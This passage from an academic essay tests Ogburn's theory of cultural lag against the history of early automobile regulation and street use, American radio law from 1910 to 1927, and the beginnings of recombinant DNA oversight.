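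Kline and Pinch suggest that if the farmers had won, the car might have become a short-distance city vehicle and railways would have remained the main transport to the countryside. This is a guess, and the farmers lost fairly quickly. Flink (1975), in *The Car Culture*, had earlier played down the opposition. He wrote that Americans greeted the car with enthusiasm, and counted 458,500 registrations by 1910. He thought rural hostility was local, lasted from about 1904 to 1906, and was aimed more at motoring than at the car. Kline and Pinch reply that Flink's own cases come from five states and that resistance went on for nearly a decade, though they found no national leadership behind it. Their argument is stronger. Still, the opposition collapsed once farmers could afford a car that suited them. The Model T, which Ford introduced in late 1908, sat high enough for rutted roads and was easy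 to repair. By 1920, 30 percent of farm households owned a car, against 24 percent of other households.

Farmers then found uses for the car that its makers had not planned. In 1903 a Kansas farmer advised others to jack up the back axle and run a belt from the wheel to a corn sheller, saw or pump. Some families ran washing machines this way, and one rancher used a Cadillac to power his sheep shears. When a farm paper asked seven manufacturers about the practice in 1906, six objected strongly, mainly because it could damage the engine or the gears. Accessory firms supported these uses, and Kline and Pinch counted 22 companies that sold kits for turning a car into a tractor. In 1915 tax assessors in Maine could not decide whether one farmer's car was a pleasure vehicle or a piece of agricultural machinery.

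Ford ended this period partly by pressure. In 1916 it told dealers they would lose their dealerships if they converted cars into trucks, and in 1918 it warned that altering a car would void the owner's warranty. It also sold farmers the kinds of machines they had been improvising, with a one-ton truck in 1917 and a tractor soon afterwards. By the early 1950s farmers had pickups and tractors, and had stopped using their cars to grind grain.

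Farmers changed what people did with cars and helped create a market for two other machines, but they did not redesign the car itself. Kline and Pinch concede that the car's basic layout, with its engine at the front and drive at the rear, was settled by 1909, and that manufacturers had more influence over it than anyone else. The Maine assessors are the more useful case for a theory of lag, because their difficulty was classification rather than slowness. They had a tax rule for each kind of property but could not tell which kind they were looking at.

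### What a street was for

The argument over cars in cities lasted longer and ended with a much larger change in the law. According to *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007), most people in American cities in 1910 thought the street was open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others, including children at play. On this view, driving fast was a misuse of the street. A Chicago judge ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged to the city, "not to the automobilists", and juries usually sided with the pedestrian.

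Early speed limits followed from that view. In 1906 the median state limit in cities was ten miles an hour, and Indiana's was eight. Limits this low cancelled the car's main advantage over the horse. They were also nearly impossible to enforce, so some people wanted the car itself to limit its speed. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring governors, devices that would shut off a car's engine at 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and their allies paid for a large campaign against the measure, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. The idea had serious support at the time. When a magazine surveyed police chiefs, 318 favoured compulsory governors and 161 opposed them.

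The Cincinnati petition alarmed the car industry, which called itself "motordom" and included manufacturers, dealers, taxi companies and motoring clubs. Its leaders concluded that they had to change what people thought a street was for, and the word "jaywalker" helped. A jay was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Local safety campaigns, often with the industry's backing, spread the word through ridicule. In Syracuse in 1913 a man in a Santa Claus suit shouted it at pedestrians through a megaphone, and in San Francisco in 1920 organisers pulled people into mock courtrooms on the street. Bunk's *Peter Norton* page dates the first arrests for jaywalking to Kansas City in 1912, but laws against it did little at first, because judges disliked them and most people ignored them.

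Los Angeles had more success. In 1924 a traffic commission led by a Studebaker salesman hired Miller McClintock, a young Harvard doctoral student, to draft an ordinance that confined downtown pedestrians to crosswalks and made them obey signals. The city put it into force in January 1925, after a week of nightly radio talks. At first the police blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that a crowd would turn and look. Cities across the country copied the ordinance. Meanwhile the manufacturers' trade association offered to analyse newspapers' accident reports for free and send back conclusions about who was to blame. Norton searched five large newspapers and found "jaywalker" or its variants in 119 articles up to the end of 1922, and in 124 from 1924 alone.

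Norton writes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the book that grew from this research, that Americans had to redefine the street as a place for cars before engineers could rebuild it for them. This reverses the order in Ogburn's example, since the customs changed before the highways were built.

The industry's argument also resembled Ogburn's. McClintock said that the old common-law rule, under which everyone had equal rights to all parts of the road, "must give way before the requirements of modern transportation". In Grand Rapids, Michigan, Boy Scouts gave pedestrians cards explaining that cutting corners had been acceptable with horse-drawn traffic, but that conditions had changed. This implied that pedestrians lagged behind the car, though one could equally have said that the car did not yet fit the street. Briggle and Mitcham's worry about the word "lag" applies here, since one party to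 the dispute was telling the other to catch up.

Norton shows what the industry wanted and how it pursued it. It is harder to tell how much the campaign achieved because, as he points out, drivers could force people off the road by speed and weight wherever there were no police. Children would probably have left the busiest streets anyway. The campaign more clearly changed whom people blamed. By 1930, most people agreed that a pedestrian who got in a car's way was at fault.

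### Thirty years early, or sixty years late

Legislators regulated powered road vehicles before cars existed. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, known as the Red Flag Act, limited road engines to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Marsden notes in *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* that Parliament had heavy traction engines in mind and acted after intense lobbying by carriage operators and railways. In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag requirement but still required someone to walk 20 yards ahead.

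Parliament relaxed these rules once cars appeared. The Locomotives on Highways Act 1896 put vehicles under three tons in a new class of "light locomotives" and exempted them from the older acts. The Act set a speed limit of 14 miles an hour, which officials could lower, and every car had to carry a bell or something similar. Heavy engines stayed under the old limits. In 1916 Commercial Motor was still reminding employers, in *The Law of Locomotives*, of the limits of four and two miles an hour that Parliament had set in 1865.

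American states began a few years later. Connecticut passed a statewide speed law in 1901, and New York required owners to register their cars that year. Massachusetts and Missouri required driving licences from 1903, but South Dakota did not until 1954. Because state and local rules differed widely, a national conference convened by Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover produced a model Uniform Vehicle Code for states in 1926 and a model ordinance for cities in 1928. The car industry used this work to spread the Los Angeles approach to pedestrians. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which gave the federal government power to set safety standards for the design of new cars.

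The length of the lag depends on which of these one counts. In the table, the British start date is 1895, about when the first cars ran on British roads. The American date is 1902, when the press was already reporting attacks on motorists and complaints that their cars were dangerous. People could have known both facts at the time.

| Response | Date | Start date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Locomotive Act | 1865 | 1895 | −30 years |
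| British Act for light vehicles | 1896 | 1895 | 1 year |
| First statewide US speed law | 1901 | 1902 | −1 year |
| First US driving licence laws | 1903 | 1902 | 1 year |
| Los Angeles traffic ordinance in force | 1925 | 1902 | 23 years |
| Uniform Vehicle Code | 1926 | 1902 | 24 years |
| Last state to require a licence | 1954 | 1902 | 52 years |
| US vehicle safety act | 1966 | 1902 | 64 years |

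The figure of minus 30 years exaggerates Parliament's foresight, because the law was written for traction engines. The rule suited those but not cars, and Parliament changed it after cars arrived. This is a small lag of the kind Ogburn described, though the delay was short and the maladjustment consisted of too much regulation. Some of the misfit was also deliberate, since carriage operators and railways had helped write the old rule.

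The 64-year figure needs as much care. It is measured from when cars first began to injure people, as if the need for the safety act arose then. By 1923 a large number of people in one city had asked for a law requiring a safety device in every car, and the delay from that year is 43 years. Ford offered seat belts and padded dashboards as options on its 1956 models, and the lag from then, when a remedy was on sale, is about ten years.

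Legislators regulated drivers almost at once and pedestrians from the 1910s and 1920s, so a failure to notice the car does not explain why, for decades, no national law covered how well a car protected people in a crash. Norton's history suggests part of the reason. Once people accepted that careless walking and driving caused accidents, they had less reason to examine the car itself. In that sense, the early rules probably helped delay the later ones. Congress acted after a triggering event, the scandal that followed Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) and the discovery that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him.

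### Laws that changed the car

In Ogburn's theory, new technology leads to new rules. The historian Lee Vinsel has collected evidence that rules also shape technology. According to the Legal History Blog (2020) notice of his book *Moving Violations*, Vinsel argues that regulation shaped the American car from the days of the horseless carriage. He thinks the rules encouraged invention rather than holding it back, because they brought together communities of scientists and engineers who worked on the same problems.

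The mechanism is clearest after 1966. In *Designing to the Test* (2015), Vinsel examines performance standards, which set the result a product must achieve in a test and leave the engineering to the manufacturer. He describes three stages. An agency must first define a risk in measurable terms, such as the force on a dummy in a crash. It must then enforce the standard. Finally, firms decide whether to build the test into their design routines. When they do, engineers begin each new model with the regulator's test in mind.

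In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90 percent within roughly five years, although no manufacturer had a system in production that could do it. Regulators and Congress later postponed the deadlines, but most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust before it leaves the car. The law came before the technology and was the main reason firms put it into production. This is a large exception under Ogburn's 1922 definition.

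Ogburn could correctly reply that Congress was responding to smog from earlier cars. This supports a weaker version of his claim about order, in which an old machine leads to a law, which leads to a new machine. But the sequence has no natural beginning. The cars of the 1960s had developed under decades of state rules about lights, brakes and speed, on streets that cities had already rearranged for them. A historian can call any link in this chain the cause and the next one the response. Sheila Jasanoff's term "co-production" describes the stronger view that technical and legal order are made together.

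The claim that technology comes first is most convincing in a narrow sense, since cars existed before anyone wrote a law specifically for them. It is much less convincing about the features that mattered most. In 1905 it was still undecided whether cars would be fast in town, whether they could use country roads, and whether drivers or pedestrians had to watch out. Courts, county boards and voters were helping to settle these questions. Los Angeles in 1925 was partly responding to the car, but it was also helping to decide what the car would be.

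### Winner's objection

Langdon Winner, a political theorist, attacked the constructivists in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), mainly for "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". He argued that they explain why one design won but seldom ask how it changed people's sense of themselves, communities, daily life or the distribution of power. He also objected to the idea of relevant groups, because somebody has to decide who is relevant, and a technology's history can then leave out people who had no say in it or were kept out of the discussion.

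Kline and Pinch answered the point about groups by saying that people who share a view of a machine also share other traits, so a historian can ask in advance whether women or African Americans, for instance, are missing from the record. They tried to do this in their own study of farm families. Nearly all the people who rebuilt cars for farm work were men, whose reputation rested partly on skill with machinery, and the new uses strengthened the belief that machines were men's business. They found one exception, a woman who farmed on her own and pulled a hay rake with her car in 1918. They also asked whether the car gave farm women more freedom or just more errands, a question about its consequences that Winner might have welcomed, but they found the evidence unclear.

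They conceded more on power, agreeing that the original model had largely neglected social structure. Other critics have made the same point. Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, doubted that the model could deal adequately with conflict between groups, although it treats such conflict as the source of new designs. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, proposed repairing the model with concepts from political economy and the sociology of organisations.

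Winner also believed that relativism, the refusal to say which account of a technology is correct, leaves people with no basis for political action. Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, replied that Winner had misunderstood both how judgement relates to action and what kind of relativism these sociologists hold. This is a fair answer, because a historian can decline to take sides while reconstructing an old dispute and still take sides afterwards. Philosophers of technology have been criticised in turn. Brey (1997), in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, reports the charge that they, including Winner, base their theories on claims about technological change that the evidence does not support.

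Norton's history of the street is probably the best evidence that the approach can handle power and consequences, but it goes well beyond the bicycle study to do so. Counting pedestrians as a relevant group does not explain why they lost. They were the larger group, and they had custom, most judges and many newspapers on their side. They lacked an organisation, money for advertising and the physical force of a car. The industry could also put direct pressure on the press. According to Roy Chapin, a founder of the Hudson car company, Chicago dealers withdrew their advertising together around 1910 until the *Chicago Tribune* became friendlier.

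Much of Ogburn's argument holds despite Winner's complaint. Well over 210,000 Americans died in traffic accidents between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the decade before, and about three-quarters of the dead in cities were pedestrians. People disagreed about who was to blame, and their disagreement shaped the law, but the deaths did not depend on how anyone interpreted the car. Ogburn was right that a machine can do harm faster than institutions learn to limit it, even while people still disagree about what the machine is.

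His theory also fits better after the argument had ended. By 1930 most Americans accepted that busy streets were mainly for cars, and cities then rebuilt themselves around that belief, adding parking lots and urban highways. From then on, the car was close to being the finished cause that his theory needs. When Congress took up vehicle safety in 1966, it considered brakes, dashboards and seat belts. Nobody with the power to decide was still proposing that cars be made unable to go faster than 25 miles an hour, as 42,000 people in Cincinnati had.

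## Radio and the causes of delay

The US Congress passed its first radio laws in 1910 and 1912, after shipwrecks, and its first broadcasting law in 1927, more than six years after regular broadcasts began. Ogburn attributed lags to general features of institutions and societies, but the same legislature, dealing with the same technology, took four months to act after the Titanic sank and more than six years to act on broadcasting. Economists and historians have argued for decades about why the broadcasting law took so long, so there is more evidence about the causes of this delay than about most.

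### Laws after shipwrecks

In January 1909 the liner *Republic* sank after a collision off the coast of Massachusetts. *June 1910*, from the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, credits the ship's radio distress call with saving 1,200 lives, and the wreck with prompting the first American radio law. The wreck moved Congress partly because radio had worked in the rescue. The law was enacted on 24 June 1910, and the website United States Early Radio History reproduces its text. From July 1911 no ocean-going passenger steamer with fifty or more people aboard could leave an American port without working radio equipment.

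The *Titanic* sank on 15 April 1912. According to a First Amendment reference site at Middle Tennessee State University, amateur operators on the East Coast then caused so much interference that they delayed the relaying of the distress signal. On 23 July Congress extended the ship rules to the Great Lakes (Department of Commerce, 1913). On 13 August President Taft signed the much broader Radio Act of 1912 (*An Act To regulate radio communication*, 1912), which required most private operators to hold a federal licence.

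Congress was slower to regulate radio than the four months between the sinking and the Radio Act suggest. United States Early Radio History explains that the act officially carried out an international convention that governments had agreed in Berlin in 1906. Congress therefore had a model for six years before it acted, about as long as it later took to pass a law for broadcasting.

### Broadcasting under a law for ships

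The 1912 act suited ships and telegraph stations that sent messages to one another. It required the Secretary of Commerce to issue licences but gave him no grounds for refusing one, which mattered little while few people wanted licences.

Regular broadcasting began on 2 November 1920, when the station KDKA in Pittsburgh announced the results of the presidential election. Westinghouse owned the station and hoped it would help sell receivers. The economist Thomas Hazlett describes what happened next in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990). The number of stations grew from 28 at the end of 1921 to 576 a year later. The Commerce Department at first put them all on a single frequency and left them to share the broadcasting hours. Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, called the first of four annual radio conferences in February 1922. When the channel filled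 up, he stopped issuing licences.

In February 1923, in a case brought by the Intercity Radio Company, a federal appeals court ruled that Hoover could not refuse a licence, though he could still choose a station's frequency and hours. He opened about 70 channels, gave the clearest ones to large companies such as AT&T and RCA, and answered new applications very slowly. The department also let a licence pass to whoever bought the station, so people who could not get a frequency by applying could buy a station that had one. The *Chicago Tribune* paid $50,000 for a station in 1924. The Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free licence instead, and in January 1926 the department replied that no frequencies were left.

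This arrangement lasted until Zenith, a radio manufacturer, refused to go along with it. Hoover had allowed the company only two hours of airtime a week, on Thursday nights. Zenith moved to a wavelength he had not assigned to it, and in April 1926 a federal court ruled that he had no power over wavelengths or hours either. Hoover did not appeal. He asked the acting attorney general for an opinion, which went against him on 8 July. By December, according to a magazine report, some 75 new stations had gone on the air, about as many had changed wavelength, and many listeners heard squeals and whistles.

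President Coolidge signed the Radio Act on 23 February 1927. It set up a five-member Federal Radio Commission, which could license stations according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". In 1934 Congress gave the work to a new Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and re-enacted the 1927 law in full.

### Was Congress simply slow?

The simplest explanation, and the one Ogburn would have given, is that a law made for ships remained in force after conditions had changed. The two court rulings show where it no longer fit.

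But officials noticed the change almost at once. The Commerce Department created a separate class of licence for broadcasters in September 1921, less than eleven months after the first KDKA programme. Members of Congress introduced dozens of bills from 1921 onwards, and three of them passed one house after 1923 but never became law. Hoover blamed the delay on the success of his own voluntary system, recalling in his memoirs that members of the congressional committees told him it was working well, "so why bother?" He had an obvious interest in remembering it that way, but a 1927 law review article also described the situation as fairly well under control until the Zenith ruling.

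If that is right, the misfit claim fails for most of the years from 1923 to 1926, at least for listeners and established stations, because officials and companies had worked out informal rules that made up for the unsuitable old statute. The Chicago unions would have disagreed, since those rules kept them off the air.

Members of Congress also disagreed about who should have the new powers. Representative Wallace White's bill gave licensing to the Secretary of Commerce, while Senator Clarence Dill's gave it to an independent commission. Universities wanted protection for their own stations and got some in the Senate bill. By 1926 almost everyone involved accepted the need for a new federal law, so slowness to see that need cannot explain why Congress had not yet passed one.

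### Coase and the missing property rights

The British economist Ronald Coase thought that Congress had misunderstood the problem. Medema (2024), in *What Happened on Blackstone Avenue?*, traces the idea behind Coase's 1959 article on the FCC to Leo Herzel, a law student who proposed in 1951 that the FCC lease channels to the highest bidder. Coase liked the proposal but hesitated for several years because he did not see how a market would deal with interference between stations on nearby frequencies.

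Coase took his answer from an English court case of 1879, in which a doctor complained that a confectioner's machinery disturbed his consulting room. He supposed that it would cost the doctor $200 to see his patients elsewhere and the confectioner $100 to stop the machinery. If the court rules for the doctor, the machinery stops, because he will not give up his right for less than $200 and the confectioner will not pay more than $100. If the court rules for the confectioner, the doctor can pay him between $100 and $200 to stop it. The ruling decides who pays, but the more valuable use continues either way, provided that someone has a clear right and the two can bargain at little cost.

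Coase argued that radio stations interfered with one another in 1926 because nobody owned a frequency. Land would be in similar chaos without property rights, since anyone could build a house on a farmer's crop and the next person could pull it down to make a car park. He thought the government could have defined rights to frequencies, sold them and left the owners to trade.

The bargaining condition limits Coase's argument. Medema shows that Coase had only a faint sense of the condition's importance when he drafted the article, and that colleagues pressed him on it. Two Washington stations that shared a wavelength agreed on their hours, and one eventually bought the other's time. An agreement among several hundred stations whose signals overlapped would have been much harder to reach.

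Coase's account is also an explanation of the delay, although he was more interested in the remedy. He wrote that the possibility of using prices "has never been seriously faced". On this view, Congress chose a poor solution because nobody had thought of a better one, which is close to Ogburn's first reason for lag, that people may not yet have invented the institution they need. Coase's evidence was largely statements by judges and officials defending the system, including a 1943 Supreme Court opinion which held that the radio spectrum was too small for everyone.

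Those statements are poor evidence of what people knew in the 1920s, and Hazlett found better evidence. In 1924 a writer in the *American Economic Review* suggested that whoever first used a wavelength should hold title to it, and in 1925 the economist Hiram Jome expected property rights to develop as a protection against interference. Coase may still have been right about auctions. Hazlett reported in an earlier version of his paper (1987) that bidding for licences was on nobody's agenda, not even that of the American Civil Liberties Union, which wanted preference for non-profit groups.

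Coase's explanation fits the years after 1959 less well. The FCC kept choosing between applicants at hearings until 1981, and then held lotteries. Congress allowed auctions only in 1993, 34 years after Coase's article, and excluded radio and television stations. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), which is sympathetic to Coase, attributes the delay partly to the difficulty of designing auctions, but also to fierce opposition from television broadcasters and the leaders of the congressional committees that supervised the FCC. Hazlett, in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, adds the regulators' own interest in influencing broadcasters. A shortage of ideas can't explain a delay that lasted three decades after a well-known economist published the idea.

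### Hazlett and the remedy in the courts

Hazlett argued that the politicians of the 1920s understood property rights and deliberately rejected them. His main evidence is a Chicago court case. In September 1926, during the months without effective regulation, a station moved close to the frequency of WGN, which the *Tribune* owned, and the *Tribune* sued in state court. On 17 November Judge Francis Wilson refused to lift a temporary injunction against the station, reasoning from the law on trade names and water rights that "priority of time creates a superiority in right". He ordered it to stay at least 50 kilocycles from WGN's frequency. The Federal Radio Commission chose the same separation for stations in large cities the following year.

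The case is known as *Oak Leaves*, after the defendant. In December both houses of Congress passed a resolution that denied any private right to a frequency and required stations to sign a waiver of any such right. White later explained that without legislation the courts would eventually have established that the first user of a wavelength had a right to it, as they had begun to do. Hazlett concluded that Congress was hurrying to prevent a solution that would have left politicians without influence over broadcasting.

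Hazlett thought the resulting law suited nearly everyone with power. Established stations kept their frequencies, paid nothing for them and faced fewer competitors, while politicians gained a say over valuable licences. The new commission declined to renew the licences of 83 stations in July 1927. It also refused to widen the broadcast band, although plenty of spectrum was unused and European countries had set aside more of it for far fewer stations. His evidence for this is strong because it consists of decisions the commission made. He has also become a campaigner on the subject, and in *Abolish the FCC* (2024) he calls it folklore that the 1927 act rescued the airwaves.

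He went further and suggested that Hoover let the chaos happen. Hoover had said he would welcome a test case, and he did not appeal the Zenith ruling even though the Intercity ruling had partly supported him. He held no radio conference in 1926 and turned down broadcasters who asked for a voluntary arrangement. These actions are consistent with a deliberate strategy, but also with Hoover holding back because the government's own lawyer had just told him he had no power to act.

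The weight Hazlett put on *Oak Leaves* is open to doubt. It was a preliminary ruling by one state judge, and he acknowledged that it settled nothing nationally. The economist Charlotte Twight objected that Congress had been moving towards a law for months before the ruling. In January 1926, ten months before it, senators were discussing a bill to make broadcasters disclaim any ownership of the airwaves. The historian Hugh Aitken thought it a lot to attribute to a single decision, but noted that people in the industry discussed the ruling widely.

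More generally, interests do not explain why the law passed in 1927, because Hoover had wanted one since about 1922 and the large stations had backed him. The clearest change by then was the collapse of the informal system in the summer of 1926.

### Moss and Fein's reply

Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, accept that Hazlett refuted Coase's history and that many lawmakers knew about private rights in frequencies but rejected them. They disagree with Hazlett about the reason, based on the hearings and floor debates.

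Moss and Fein found a fear that a few companies would control what Americans heard. In January 1926 Senator James Couzens asked a Commerce Department lawyer whether one company could buy every station in Chicago. The lawyer said that none had yet tried, which did not reassure Couzens. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas pointed out that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, other people could start new ones, but that the number of stations was limited. Hoover had made a similar point in 1924. Moss and Fein compare a market in frequencies to a market in votes, which would also put votes in the hands of those who valued them most, but which nobody would accept on that ground.

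They also point to a section of the 1927 act that barred foreigners from holding licences. Station owners were unlikely to have asked for a rule that reduced the number of people who could buy their stations. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since the rule also kept out foreign competitors.

Speeches are weaker evidence of motive than decisions, because politicians choose arguments that sound good in public. The results also fit poorly with what the speakers said they wanted. Educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933, while the commercial networks prospered. Moss and Fein concede that regulators favoured the networks, but say this may have been because bland national programmes seemed to pose little risk of tyranny. Hazlett (2014) treats the 1934 re-enactment as key evidence of what Congress had intended. By then members had watched the commission work for seven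 years, and they kept the law as it was. That counts against the idea that they wanted variety above all, though a legislature may also keep a law because it is easier than writing another.

The dispute over politicians' motives does little to explain the delay. Whether self-interested or sincere, politicians would have refused to let the courts allocate frequencies, and could have gone on arguing about who should control the licences. Both accounts depend on the events of 1926 to explain why the law came in early 1927.

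### Triggering events

The political scientist John Kingdon studied this kind of timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), for which he interviewed people in Washington about how issues came to the attention of government. He found that problems, proposals and political moods developed more or less separately. A law became possible when the three came together, a moment he called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so the people who succeed are often those who already have a proposal and are waiting for a problem to attach it to.

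In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, meaning sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and officials learn about at nearly the same time. He found that their effects varied and that much depended on whether organised groups were ready to use them. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones looked at longer periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). In their account, a small circle of specialists can run a policy for decades with little outside interest, until attention suddenly rises, new people and institutions get involved, and the policy changes greatly in a short time.

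The radio record fits these accounts fairly well. The table gives each interval from a date that people could have recognised at the time.

| Starting point | Response | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin Convention, 1906 | Radio Act, August 1912 | About 6 years |
| *Republic* sinks, January 1909 | Ship radio law, June 1910 | 17 months |
| *Titanic* sinks, April 1912 | Stricter ship rules, July 1912 | 99 days |
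| *Titanic* sinks, April 1912 | Radio Act, August 1912 | 120 days |
| Regular broadcasting, November 1920 | Radio Act, February 1927 | 6 years 3 months |
| Attorney general's opinion, July 1926 | Radio Act, February 1927 | 230 days |
| Coase's article, 1959 | Congress allows auctions, 1993 | 34 years |

Both Radio Acts followed about six years in which a model or a draft already existed, and both passed within eight months of a crisis. Congress acted about twice as fast after the *Titanic* sank, a much more shocking event than a summer of bad reception. But that difference is smaller than the difference between the years before each crisis and the months after it, so the delay can't be explained mainly by Congress handling disasters quickly and economic disputes slowly. Poor reception had annoyed listeners since 1921 without forcing anyone to act. Only after July 1926 was there a problem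 that everyone noticed and that Hoover plainly had no power to fix.

Radio policy also went through the long quiet that Baumgartner and Jones describe. Between 1923 and 1926, Hoover and the large companies settled most questions at conferences. After the Zenith ruling they could no longer do so, and Congress made a large change within a few months. The basic arrangement for broadcasters then lasted more than sixty years.

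These accounts share a weakness with Ogburn's. A policy window is easy to identify after a law has passed, but much harder to identify before then. The wreck of the *Republic* led to a law that covered only passenger ships, and in 1910 nobody could have known that a bigger disaster would produce a general law two years later. Birkland's work is the most useful here because he included events that changed little.

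### How much Ogburn's list explains

A defender of Ogburn could say that his six reasons already account for interests, since one of them is that one group may feel the need for a change while another has to pay for it. This fits the accident laws, where employers benefited from the old rules for a long time, and the wait for auctions, where broadcasters would have had to pay for something they had been getting free.

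Ogburn's list fits the years from 1920 to 1927 much less well. The large broadcasters asked for a federal law and did not expect it to hurt them. The quarrel was over who would control the licences. The list leaves out people who agree that an institution is necessary but block one another's versions of it. It also leaves out officials who might gain from letting a problem get worse, which matters if Hazlett is right about Hoover. The lawmakers Moss and Fein describe fit worst of all, because their attachment to free speech was a reason to pass a law.

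If the list included any conflict of interests or principles, it would cover radio completely, and Coase's missing idea and Hazlett's bargain would both become examples of lag. But the list is already broad, and this change would make it fit every delay, so none could count against it. Historians could attribute the speed of any law to the presence or absence of conflict. With the narrower list, they can at least check whether a particular cause was present. For example, lack of invention explains well why nobody proposed auctions in 1925, but it is a bad explanation for the delay after 1959.

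The cause claim also holds that a delay does not come from accidents of the case. Radio supports this for the lack of a law in 1925, but not for the way the delay ended. General features explain the lack of a law well enough. Two houses had to agree on one bill, the informal system worked for those with influence, and there was no emergency, none of which was peculiar to radio. The end of the delay depended on narrower things, such as Zenith's decision to defy the Commerce Department, a ruling that differed from an earlier one, and Hoover's choice not to appeal. If he had appealed and won, Congress might have gone on arguing for several more years, with the same technology and the same institutions.

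## Genetic engineering and the claim that law follows

Genetic engineering is probably the best-known case of people writing rules for a technology in advance, which makes it an obvious difficulty for the claim that law follows technology. American biologists were working under federal safety guidelines more than six years before regulators approved the first drug made with genetic engineering. By contrast, Americans had listened to regular radio broadcasts for six years before Congress passed a law to govern them.

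Sheila Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's programme in science and technology studies, draws a more radical conclusion from cases like this one. She thinks it is usually a mistake to ask whether the technology or the law came first, because people make the two together.

### Co-production

Jasanoff (2004), in *States of Knowledge*, uses the term co-production for the idea that the ways people know and represent the world are "inseparable from the ways in which we choose to live in it". Scientists can't establish a fact without money, laboratories and some agreement about whom to trust, and governments rely on facts to decide who is mentally ill or which chemicals a factory may release. So a large change in what people know tends to come with a change in how they organise themselves, and Jasanoff does not treat either as the cause of the other.

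She disagrees here with the social construction of technology, objecting that the phrase makes society sound like something already finished that explains everything else. In her view, a historian has to explain the social groups and their interests as well as the machine.

Her clearest illustration is a variety of sugar cane called Uba, which small farmers in Mauritius, then a British colony, took up in the 1920s and 1930s. It grew heavily but contained less sucrose than the canes on the large plantations. Sugar factories paid small farmers by weight, so the farmers profited from Uba while the factories got less sugar for their money. When sugar prices fell, the factories announced in 1937 that they would pay 15 per cent less for Uba. The farmers rioted and the island's economy stopped. The British government settled the matter largely by giving the farmers new hybrid canes, which yielded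 so well that little of the dispute remained. It also set up a board to arbitrate between farmers and factories. The board stopped the factories from making unlawful deductions, but its chemical tests showed that the small farmers' canes were poorer in sucrose, which strengthened the case for paying less.

Ogburn could have called this a lag, since the payment rule stayed the same after a new cane arrived and eventually no longer fitted. But the rule was also a reason farmers grew that cane, and the government's main remedy was to change the cane. Jasanoff's description covers more of what happened. Still, Uba had less sucrose regardless of the agreed price, and a historian needs that fact to explain why the factories objected.

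### The story that law lags

In *Making Order*, Jasanoff (2007) traces the law-lag narrative to Ogburn, though others were saying similar things at the time. *Willard Hurst, Technological Change, and the Transformation of American Public Law* quotes the philosopher John Dewey's remark that political and legal forms had adapted to industry only "piecemeal and haltingly, with great lag".

She thinks the story survives partly because of how judges and scientists present their work. Judges have to justify decisions from statutes and earlier cases, so even a very new idea looks like an old one. Scientists win prizes and patents for novelty, so they emphasize it. People who rely on these accounts will therefore see scientists as inventive and judges as reluctant. The sociologist Neil Smelser had already questioned the assumption that science leads. He pointed to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the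 1954 ruling against segregated schools, in which the Supreme Court cited social science. He argued that the research had not changed the judges' thinking and only supported a moral consensus that had been growing for years.

In November 2025 Jasanoff made the case against the narrative in the Clarendon lectures at Oxford. According to the abstracts in the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*, she argued that law does as much as science to create the conditions in which people understand their lives and choose their goals. In a lecture on time, she argued that judges and legislators absorb ideas about progress and then use them to justify varying degrees of deference to scientists. She was responding to the inference many people draw from the "law lag", that scientists and engineers are entitled to take the lead in regulating themselves. Lawyers also decide which past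 decisions count and which future harms deserve protection now, as when children sue over climate change, and these choices settle who bears the risks of a technology. In an accompanying interview, described in the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Science, Technology and the Law* (2026), she also questioned the assumption that invention always serves the public good.

She criticizes a cruder view than Ogburn's. He thought that material culture usually changes first, and she acknowledges that he found inventiveness in society as well as in technology. She makes two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that law helps to make technologies. The second is that believing in the lag has political effects, because it gives people a reason to leave the rules to experts. Genetic engineering is a good case for testing both.

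### Thirteen years of rules

In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. DNA joined from different sources is called recombinant DNA. Berg planned to put it into live *E. coli*, but dropped the plan after another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected that the bacterium might escape and infect people. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) describes what followed, and was written for a research institute that wanted to compare the episode with preparations for advanced AI.

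In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference about a method he had developed with Stanley Cohen that made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. The scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The Academy formed a committee under Berg, which in July 1974 called on biologists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they could meet to discuss the risks. Some biologists disagreed, but all of them complied.

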